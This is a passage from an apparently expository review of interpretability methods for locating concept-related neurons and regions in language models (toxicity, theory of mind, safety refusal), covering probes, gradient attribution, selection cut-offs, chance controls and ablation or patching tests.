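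A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), applied the same two contrasts to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with more discouraging results. The researchers set the top 1 percent of units to zero, then did the same with random units and with the least active ones. Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger loss of accuracy on any benchmark. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing the units from the arithmetic contrast also impaired theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. AlKhamissi and colleagues had checked which answer the model assigned the higher probability, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate its answer. This difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement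 between the studies, but not why removing units for the wrong task did more damage.

Results also depend on which texts are contrasted. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested predictions about theory of mind in 13 models with several localisers. For the first prediction, the estimated effect was 0.59 with one set of texts, 0.19 with another, and 0.14 when the units had to pass two contrasts. Left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same question differ far less than sentences and non-words do. So a localiser for political stance is more likely to resemble the theory-of-mind searches than the successful search for language.

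### From a probe to value vectors

A third method scores a neuron's weights instead of its activity. As described earlier, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream at GPT-2 medium's last layer. The trained probe is itself a vector $w$ of 1,024 numbers, the same length as a value vector, so the two can be compared directly. Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the probe and the value vector $v_i$ of every neuron,

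$$\cos(w, v_i) = \frac{w \cdot v_i}{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

and kept the 128 neurons with the highest values. They then read off the tokens that each neuron promotes most, which are those whose word vectors have the largest dot product with its value vector.

The resulting lists show that the region mixes different kinds of vocabulary. Neuron 255 of layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", neuron 2669 of layer 18 promotes "whining", "idiots" and "smug", and neuron 1438 of layer 19 promotes sexual vocabulary. Lee and colleagues then stacked the 128 value vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions that a set of vectors share. The first direction corresponds to insults and profanity, and the next two are largely sexual. The third includes "girlfriends" and words for women's bodies. Lee and colleagues attribute this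 to the dataset and the model.

Once the probe exists, this method takes very little compute. Comparing all 98,304 value vectors with the probe takes about 100 million multiplications, and the model doesn't have to run. The method also accounts for what neurons write, which the expert score does not.

However, the method depends on what the probe has learned. The words closest to Lee and colleagues' probe are nearly all obscenities, so neurons that promote polite contempt would probably rank low. The method also measures only a neuron's direct contribution to the final layer. A neuron in layer 3 that causes toxic text by activating other neurons in layer 15 could have a value vector unrelated to the probe.

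### Gradient attribution

Gradient methods estimate how much a neuron contributes to a prediction. The gradient $\partial P/\partial w$ is the rate at which the probability $P$ of a chosen word changes as the neuron's activation $w$ changes. A single backward pass through the network, from output to input, computes the gradients for all neurons.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced the best-known version, to find the neurons behind single facts. The model filled in a missing word, and each neuron's score measured its contribution to the probability of the right answer. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's activation in the normal run, the score is

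$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the gradient as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal level. If only this activation varies, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting the activation to zero.

The gradient at a neuron's normal activation can be misleading on its own. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0.8 beyond that. If the neuron's normal activation is 2, the gradient there is zero and the neuron seems irrelevant. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 gives the correct value, 0.6. Researchers approximate the integral by adding up the gradients at perhaps 16 or 20 intermediate levels, which multiplies the computation by the same number. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applied integrated gradients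 to a broader concept, the truthfulness of statements, and scored units in both the feed-forward blocks and the attention modules.

Goodfire researchers Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared the simpler product of activation and gradient with other scores in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used each score to pick the five most important neurons per layer of Llama 3.1 8B for each of a million prompts, then grouped neurons that were often picked together. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers had little effect. A group could qualify by passing both tests within a single layer.

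| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the value vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups from the first row with their members shuffled | 2.91% |

All the scores that don't use gradients did slightly worse than shuffled groups, which were not entirely random because they consisted of neurons that the gradient score had already selected. This is good evidence that a strongly active neuron need not matter much for the prediction. It is less direct evidence against expert scores and contrast localisers, which look for a difference in activity between two sets of texts rather than high activity on one prompt. Most of the neuron groups served purposes such as completing common phrases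 or suppressing particular words. In a classification of one set of groups, topic groups accounted for only 3 percent of the explained prompts.

Gradient scores tend to pick up neurons that matter for almost everything. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the most important for more than 20 percent of prompts and excluded them from their groups.

The bigger obstacle for a concept such as toxicity is choosing a definite output to differentiate, because an insult can take countless forms, unlike the answer to "What is the capital of France?" If the researcher chooses the probability of one swear word, the method will find neurons for that word.

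### QRNCA and NEAT

Two recent methods get around this problem in different ways. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, introduced Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), which turns every question into a multiple-choice question. The model then has to produce only the letter of the right option, however long the answer is. The method has four steps:

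1. Chen and colleagues put each question into three prompt templates and shuffle the options. They compute integrated gradients for the letter of the right answer, sum them over the templates, and divide by the total for all neurons. The result is the neuron attribution, $\text{na}$. The neurons that reach at least a fifth of the highest score form the question's cluster.
2. They reduce the scores of neurons that appear in many clusters. If a neuron appears in $c$ of the $C$ clusters, its weight is $\text{ica} = \log\frac{C}{c+1}$.
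3. They multiply $\text{na}$ by $\text{ica}$ and keep the 20 neurons with the highest product.
4. They remove common neurons, which appear in more than 30 percent of all clusters.

The weight in the second step resembles the one search engines use to discount words that occur in most documents. The paper's set of school subjects has 552 questions, so a neuron that appears in 3 clusters has a weight of 4.9 and a neuron that appears in 150 has a weight of 1.3. The common neurons promoted punctuation, words such as "and", the names of months, and the letters B and C. Some of these neurons were evidently related to the multiple-choice format rather than the subject of the question.

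These corrections made a large difference in Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues doubled the activation of the selected neurons and compared the effect on the question they came from with the effect on unrelated questions. The ratio of the first effect to the second was 41.2 for questions in different languages and 4.4 for questions on school subjects. Leaving the common neurons in reduced the language ratio to 10.4. Neurons chosen for high activation alone had ratios of about 1, so they affected unrelated questions about as much as their own. Ratios exaggerate differences when the effect on unrelated questions is close to zero, but the ordering of the methods is clear. Locating the neurons for one question took 120 seconds on three graphics processors, or about 18 hours for all 552 questions.

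The paper also reports "visible localized regions" in Llama, which are bright patches on a heatmap of neurons' total scores. The heatmap has one row for each of the 32 layers and one column for each of the 11,008 neurons in a layer. For school subjects, patches appear in layers 10 to 15. A patch's vertical position shows which layers it is in, but its horizontal position and width have no meaning, because reordering the neurons within a layer would scatter the patches without changing what the model does. The regions for school subjects also overlap considerably, with a rate of 0.35 to 0.49 for any two subjects, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for any two languages.

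Multiple-choice questions could suit political opinions, since a model can choose between statements of different positions. They suit toxicity less well, because toxicity often depends on wording, and the model doesn't write the options.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, start from a concept instead of a question. They averaged GPT-2 large's last-layer activations over all tokens of 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments, which gave a single concept vector. They then fed this vector into the model as though it were the embedding of a word, and listed words $T$ that represent the concept. The score of a neuron is the total change in the log-probabilities of these words when they set the neuron to zero:

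$$E = \sum_{u \in T} \big|\log p_{\text{without}}(u) - \log p_{\text{with}}(u)\big|$$

The paper's title uses the term "neuron attribution", but the score is computed by ablation, without gradients. It needs only one test per neuron, rather than one per neuron for each example. GPT-2 large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, so with 2,000 examples the number of tests falls from about 369 million to 184,320.

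The shortcuts have drawbacks. The model normally receives word embeddings at its input, so an average of last-layer activations may be unlike any input it received in training. After removing a neuron, Kavuri and colleagues pass the result straight to the output, so they miss any effect that depends on the later layers. Because the formula uses absolute values, a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as highly as one that promotes them.

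Kavuri and colleagues tested the effect of removing the top ten neurons on ten of the comments used to build the concept vector. Without these neurons, the average probability of the correct last token was about 0.000005. Without the ten neurons with the highest activations, it was 0.007, which is also very low. Since all the test sentences were hateful, the result doesn't show whether the model lost hateful language specifically or the ability to predict text in general.

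Their test on gender is more informative because it measures accuracy for both men and women. The model had to identify a person's gender from a short biography. After they removed 11 "male" neurons, accuracy for men fell from 98 to 5 percent, while accuracy for women rose from 95 to 99 percent. The model now answered "female" almost every time rather than simply breaking down. The neurons evidently influence which gendered words the model produces, but the test doesn't show whether they represent a stereotype.

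A score that removes one neuron at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They kept these six and removed nearly all other neurons in the same layers, which hardly affected the predictions. Removing all six then disrupted the predictions severely, but removing any one of them made almost no difference, so a score that removes one neuron at a time would have ranked all six near the bottom.

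### Where to put the cut-off

All of these methods rank units, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for the region. The simplest rule is to keep the top $k$ units, or the top 1 percent. This rule always returns a region of the chosen size, even if no unit has anything to do with the concept. Suau and colleagues found that results were sensitive to $k$ when they set neurons to zero, and that the best value differed between models.

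A threshold lets the scores determine the region's size. Suau and colleagues' final method includes every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, which avoids choosing $k$. But about half of irrelevant neurons would score above 0.5 by chance, so the region is very large. This is workable because the method barely changes neurons only slightly above the threshold. *SGM* (2025) applies the same score to models that process images as well as text, and its threshold is adjustable.

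Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 on average precision for everyday concepts such as "cat". Higher thresholds selected fewer neurons, and the number fell faster in small models than in large ones. The same threshold can thus select very different shares of two models' neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead sets the threshold at a percentile of each model's scores. This makes models easier to compare, but the analyst's choice of percentile then largely determines the size of the region.

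Another option is to run the search on several datasets and keep only the units that appear every time. *SEDATE* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to aggressive language. For each language it selects the $k$ neurons whose activity is most concentrated in aggressive texts, and then takes the intersection as a core set. To compare two languages with sets $A$ and $B$, it uses the Jaccard index,

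$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. An intersection helps to exclude neurons that respond to one language's swear words. It also excludes neurons for forms of aggression that only some of the languages express in a recognisable way. Each added dataset can only shrink the region, so its size depends partly on how many datasets the analyst includes.

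The studies described above arrived at regions of very different sizes:

| Study | Rule | Size of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | Top 10 | 10 of 184,320 neurons |
| Chen and colleagues | Top 20 without common neurons | 13 to 15 of 352,256 neurons per question, on average |
| Lee and colleagues | Top 128 | 128 of 98,304 neurons |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Top 0.125 to 1 percent | 164 to 1,311 of 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B |
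| Suau and colleagues | AUROC above 0.5 | Every neuron that beats chance |

The concepts and models differ, so the table doesn't show that any of these sizes is wrong. But most of the numbers are round because a person picked them. Lee and colleagues tried values other than 128 and got similar results. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested four sizes for language but only the top 1 percent for reasoning and theory of mind, and they acknowledge that this may not match the true number of specialised units.

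There may be no true number of units to select. A gap between high and low scores would be a natural boundary, but Shilov and colleagues' results suggest a more gradual transition. Their groups explained about 6.7 percent of prompts when limited to 16 neurons each, and 10.3 percent when limited to 128, a limit they call arbitrary.

The cut-off can also affect where the region seems to lie. Shilov and colleagues take five neurons from every layer for each prompt, so every layer they search is represented at the start. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of language-specific neurons, optionally limits how many neurons can come from one layer so that none dominates. Such rules are reasonable, but they may be part of the reason a concept later appears to be spread over many layers.

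Researchers can check whether the same procedure selects the same units when it is repeated. *Neural FOXP2* draws new samples from its texts, repeats the selection, and reports the average share of the original neurons that reappear. Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated their search eight times in GPT-2 with different sentences and found a Jaccard index of about 0.8. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with that index share about 889. Stability improved little beyond 300 sentences containing the concept, so they used 400. However, a stable region can still be the wrong one, because a confound such as swearing recurs in every sample.

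Agreement is lower when the scoring methods differ. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) compared the top 10 to 50 neurons that several methods selected for parts of speech. The paper's own method, which compares a neuron's mean activation on one concept with its mean on all others, had an overlap of at least 0.23 with every other method but one. It overlapped most with a method based on nearly the same idea. Two careful studies that score the same model differently could therefore report largely different toxicity neurons.

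## Checking that the region is not a product of chance

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. With so many neurons, some will separate any two groups of texts by chance, and these will rank near the top.

### What luck alone produces

Suppose a researcher compares 10 toxic texts with 10 clean ones, and a neuron's activation has no relation to the difference between them. All orderings of the 20 activation values are then equally likely. There are

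$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

ways to choose which ten places in the ordering go to the toxic texts, and in one of them the toxic texts take the top ten. An irrelevant neuron therefore gets a perfect AUROC of 1 with probability 1 in 184,756. Among 458,752 such neurons, the researcher can expect two or three with a perfect score, and as many again with a score of 0. More than 4,000 would reach 0.81. In their search for theory-of-mind units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared ten stories with ten others and kept the top 1 percent of units. Luck alone could have filled a region of that size with units that separated the stories well, which may partly explain the weak results.

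Larger samples help a great deal. With $n_1$ toxic and $n_0$ clean texts, an irrelevant neuron's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

For the 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments that Suau and colleagues used, the standard deviation of an irrelevant neuron's AUROC is about 0.014. If the researcher tested every neuron at the usual 5 percent level, the threshold would be an AUROC of 0.524, and about 23,000 irrelevant neurons would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 percent or less. A neuron then needs an AUROC of about 0.575 to pass, which is 5.2 standard deviations above 0.5.

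Both calculations assume that the texts are independent, that an irrelevant neuron's values follow the same distribution in both groups, and that ties are rare. Comments from the same talk-page quarrel are not independent, so chance scores would vary more than the formula implies. If the toxic comments are longer and a neuron's value for each text is its highest activation, the distributions differ even for irrelevant neurons. The threshold of 0.575 also relies on a normal approximation far out in the tail. Neither calculation requires the neurons to be independent. Correlations between neurons don't change the expected number of lucky neurons, but they make the actual number vary more and the Bonferroni threshold stricter than necessary.

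A neuron can pass the threshold with only a weak signal. At an AUROC of 0.575, the toxic comment has the higher value in only 57.5 percent of pairs. But the toxicity signal in single neurons is often weak, so a strict threshold can exclude neurons that carry some of it. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected units that are false positives.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for sentiment in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The method gives every feature an artificial twin, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the labels. A classifier receives both, and a feature counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it clearly more than on its twin. With a target of 10 percent false discoveries, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most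 active autoencoder features, of which about 13 could be false. The features that weren't selected may still carry information about sentiment, because when several features carry the same information, this kind of classifier tends to rely on one and ignore the others. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's description of the remaining 75 percent as noise or spurious correlations. The limit on false discoveries depends on a normal distribution fitting the features, which is doubtful for values that are mostly zero.

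### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ostensibly asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many small volumes of the scan without correcting for the number of tests, which demonstrated how easily that analysis could produce chance findings.

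*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that yields an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and looked for correlations between its activations and the reviews' sentiment. Many were significant before correction for multiple comparisons. Correction would probably remove these, but a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and that result is harder to dismiss.

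A random network can support such a probe because different words still enter it as different vectors, and much of that difference survives the random layers. The probe can then learn which words go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing. Beating chance is therefore too low a standard. The paper instead compares a result from the trained model, $T$, with results $T_1, \dots, T_B$ from the same analysis of $B$ randomised networks:

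$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Layers better, by a wide margin | Only middle layers better |
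| Coordinates of named places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | Final layers clearly better |

For the place names, the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The test measures what the trained layers add to the information already in the word vectors.

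Despite the sentiment result, BERT may still compute something about sentiment. The later layers were increasingly better than the random networks, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to confirm the difference. But toxicity probes could have the same problem, because swear words alone are strong evidence of toxicity. The 94 percent accuracy of Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe is hard to interpret without the accuracy of the same probe on a randomised GPT-2 medium.

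The test also works better for a whole region than for single neurons, because testing all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B individually with a Bonferroni correction would require more than nine million random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. In its example, a model has an input $X$ of 0 or 1 and two units, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing $B$ shows that $A$ alone gives the right output, and removing $A$ shows the same for $B$. Testing more inputs won't show which unit matters, and neither will preferring the smallest region, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Forcing $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation based on $B$ alone fails to predict. In a large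 network, nobody knows in advance which experiment will distinguish the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting all of them that fit. Two teams could therefore find different toxicity regions in the same model without either having made a mistake.

### Held-out texts and split halves

The simplest check is to set aside some texts before the search and score the selected neurons on them afterwards. A neuron that ranked highly only by luck will score an AUROC of about 0.5 on these texts. One that does track the concept usually scores a little lower than before too, because luck probably contributed to its high rank. The correction for multiple tests is also milder, because the researcher now tests only the selected neurons. For 100 neurons and a separate set of 500 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, the Bonferroni threshold is an AUROC of about 0.55.

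Many plausible findings fail this check. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79 percent of a random sample of autoencoder features received a rule describing when they are active, but only 26 percent passed a held-out test. Kavuri and colleagues did not run a held-out test for hate speech and instead reused ten of the texts from their search.

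A region can pass the held-out test and still be an arbitrary selection from many equally good neurons. To check for this, researchers split the texts into two halves, run the search on each, and compare the overlap between the two regions with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on the regions' size. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B would share about two neurons, but two random sets that each contain half the model's neurons would share about half their members. An overlap close to chance means the selection is mostly noise. A moderate overlap suggests a stable core surrounded by neurons that others could easily replace.

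*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) made a similar comparison for 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the for loop, in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam generated two sets of prompts for each element and, for each set, selected the 5 percent of neurons (7,373) that responded most to the element. The two selections typically shared 84 percent of their neurons, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. Both sets placed the same eight basic snippets per element in different surrounding code, so the overlap might have been lower with other snippets. Changing the mixture of surrounding code changed the neurons' scores more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the same mixture did.

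### A second dataset, language or wording

Testing the region on a second dataset is stricter than testing it on another half of the same dataset, because the two halves share the same quirks. Researchers can check whether the original region separates new texts that contain the concept from those that don't, and whether a new search finds the same region. If many neurons in the model respond to the concept, the original region can separate the new texts even when the new search finds a different region. If both checks fail, the region probably reflects something peculiar to the first dataset. For toxicity, the second dataset can be in another language, as in *SEDATE*.

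Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated four published searches for the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests. They ran the searches on ten datasets and computed the Jaccard index for all ten regions at once. They could not reproduce the search for safety layers. The others gave these results across several models:

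| Units selected | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap without units that also matter for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, SNIP score | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, Wanda score | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights of a small add-on used in fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Ten random selections of 1 percent of a model's weights would share almost nothing, so most of these regions are not pure chance. The measure is also strict, since a unit counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. An overlap of 0.28 among ten regions could correspond to 0.66 between any two, if every unit outside the common core appeared in only one region. The second column of figures is more worrying, because much of what the regions share seems to be units that the model needs for any request, and the part specific to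 safety changes considerably with the data.

Nine of the ten datasets were samples from one source. In one test on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, which looked like convergence. When Li and colleagues instead added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap fell by 23.7 percent. Repeated samples from one source can therefore make a region look more stable than it is.

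*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher stability for safety neurons chosen with a probe. Across ten models, the average Jaccard index was 90.2 percent between two datasets of harmful prompts, and 76.8 percent when only the random seed for training the probe changed. Part of the higher stability comes from comparing two regions instead of ten. Behrouzi and colleagues also kept the same harmless prompts, which came from a collection of reasoning problems. Neurons that distinguish reasoning problems from other requests would recur with any harmful dataset. Replacing the harmless prompts as well would test whether such neurons explain some of the stability.

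Even rewording the test sentences can change which region is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them. When they examined how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging over all templates would hide this split.

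Milder rewording seems to change circuits less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text. In one task with Qwen2.5 7B, the circuits for the original and a reworded instruction shared 74.9 percent of their connections, while random circuits shared less than 5 percent. Circuits from two halves of the original data shared only 65 to 70 percent, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample would.

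### Shuffled labels and random weights

A shuffled-label test needs no new texts. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels "toxic" and "clean" among the texts, repeats the entire search, and records the highest AUROC of any neuron. After a thousand repetitions, the highest AUROC from the real labels should exceed at least 95 percent of these maxima. If it doesn't, the search finds neurons that fit random labels as well as the real ones. The test accounts for correlations between neurons, and it takes little compute because the model's activations can be reused. Wilam ran a version of this test on 31 Python elements, and for each one the real response was at least seven times the 95th percentile of the shuffled responses.

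Shuffling cannot detect a confound, because it breaks the link between neurons and swearing along with the link to toxicity. A network with random weights can help, because if it yields an equally good region, the region probably reflects the words in the texts more than anything the model has learned. In Wilam's untrained network, the two selections shared 28 percent of their neurons, more than five times the chance level. Someone who found the same overlap in a trained model and compared it only with chance would have mistaken it for a discovery.

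Autoencoder features need the same comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. However, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So a feature for one particular slur could easily come from a random network, but a feature for contempt in varied wording would be much harder to explain that way.

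### Other seeds and later versions of the model

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which adds another source of chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. Just 30 percent of the features were shared. That percentage depends partly on how similar two features must be to count as the same. Researchers usually require the cosine similarity of their directions to be above some threshold, such as the 0.7 in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026).

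Smaller autoencoders learn more consistent features across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8 percent of features had a match under another seed when the autoencoder had 512 features, compared with 87.0 percent at 4,096 and 54.5 percent at 32,768. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The unstable ones often divide up the same small group of directions differently under each seed. So if a toxicity feature disappears under a new seed, its information may still be present, spread over other features.

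The neurons that respond most to a given input can also change during training. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Wilam followed the same 169 Python elements through OpenCoder's training. The set of neurons that responded most to each element was still changing after two trillion tokens, long after the model's predictions at the positions tested had stopped improving. Only 14 percent of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still selected at the end. Removing the earlier selection from the final model had no clearly greater effect than removing random neurons.

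These changes happened during pretraining at a constant learning rate, and they slowed in a later phase when the rate fell. They don't contradict Sweeney's finding of stable coordinates, which concerned the residual stream and much shorter further training. But after substantial further training, the search for toxicity neurons needs repeating.

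## Testing whether the region causes the behaviour

A region can pass every check for chance and still matter little for what the model does, so finding out whether the model uses it requires intervening on it. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched seven models for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, separately for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Searches on two halves of the sentences found largely the same units, with an overlap of 63 to 95 percent across phenomena. The researchers then removed the units and measured how often each model still preferred the grammatical sentence. This rate did not fall significantly more for phenomena with higher overlap.

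### Necessity and sufficiency

A region is necessary for a behaviour if the model cannot produce the behaviour without it. It is sufficient if the model can produce the behaviour even when everything outside it is disrupted. In the earlier example of units A and B, either one could produce the output alone, so each was sufficient and neither was necessary. If the output appeared only when both were active, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

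Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that ordinary ablation only tests whether the removed parts are necessary. A model can lose a behaviour when just one necessary part is missing, so a successful ablation doesn't show that the researcher has found all the relevant parts.

To test sufficiency, Hanna and colleagues give the model a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". They replace all activity outside the region with activity from a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers "are", the region's faithfulness is

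$$F = \frac{m_{\text{region}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 for the clean input, −4 for the corrupted one and 2.8 when only the region processes the clean input, then $F = 6.8/8 = 0.85$, so the region recovers 85 percent of the behaviour. A value above 1 suggests that parts outside the region work against the behaviour. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, warn that $F$ can be misleadingly large when the clean and corrupted scores are close together.

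A less demanding test is to activate the region and see whether the behaviour appears. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) did this with concepts such as Paris. Fixing the activation of the neuron most selective for a concept made the output worse, but the concept did not appear. Adding a direction spread over many units did make the concept appear. For example, a story about nothing in particular turned to the Eiffel Tower. A neuron can therefore be highly selective for a concept without being sufficient to produce it.

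### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | What happens to the unit's activation $a$ | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | It becomes 0 | Whether the model needs the unit's output at all, including its usual level |
| Mean ablation | It becomes the unit's average over many texts | Whether the model needs the unit's variation from text to text |
| Damping | It becomes $\alpha a$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 | Whether a weaker signal weakens the behaviour, and by how much |
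| Activation patching | It becomes the unit's activation on another text | Whether the unit carries the difference between the two texts |
| Causal tracing | It returns to its original value while the input stays corrupted | Whether the original information at this place is enough to restore the behaviour |

Activation patching works best with matched pairs of texts, because any difference between the texts can affect the result. For example, a researcher could copy one attention head's activation from the model's run on "You did a damn stupid job" into its run on "You did a damn good job". If the model then continues as though the comment were an insult, the head carries information about the insult that the model uses.

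Causal tracing takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the original prompt and stores its activations. In another run, the researcher corrupts the input, for instance by adding random noise to the vectors of the most important words. The last run repeats the corrupted one but restores the original activation at a single place, such as one layer at one token. Suppose the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when noise obscures "France", and rises to 0.45 with the restoration. The recovery is

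$$\frac{0.45 - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1} = 0.5$$

so this place restores half of the lost probability.

Recovery is evidence that the region is sufficient for the behaviour under these conditions, but it is little evidence that the region is necessary. If A and B can each produce the output alone, restoring A recovers it completely, even though B could have produced it without A. Patching a corrupted activation into A during a clean run would miss A's role, because B would still produce the output.

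### Why zeroing can mislead

Zero is not a neutral value for every unit. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and its small variations carry information about toxicity. Setting it to zero removes that information, but also shifts the activation by about 10, five times the width of its normal range. Later layers then receive an input unlike anything in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Hanna and colleagues therefore argue that a loss of performance after zero ablation can't show whether the unit was important.

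Mean ablation would set this unit to about 10, which removes its variation but keeps its usual level. It is less suitable for a unit that is always either 0 or 10, because the average of 5 may never occur normally. Damping has a similar problem, since halving an activation of 10 also gives 5. Activation patching uses a value that the unit actually takes on some text, which is why Hanna and colleagues prefer it, but that value can still be unusual in combination with the activations of other units.

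How much this matters depends on the kind of unit. Zero is an ordinary value for most feed-forward neurons, which are close to zero on most tokens. Tigges and colleagues could zero the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in their model with little loss. The localiser studies set coordinates of the residual stream to zero, and these have no comparable resting level.

### Control regions and control tasks

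Removing almost any part of a model can do some damage, so researchers also apply the same intervention to a control region. Using an equal number of randomly chosen units as the control shows how much damage to expect from the size of the region alone. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing units chosen with a localiser reproduced the overall errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Disturbing an equal number of random units reproduced them just as well, so the result did not depend on which units the localiser had picked.

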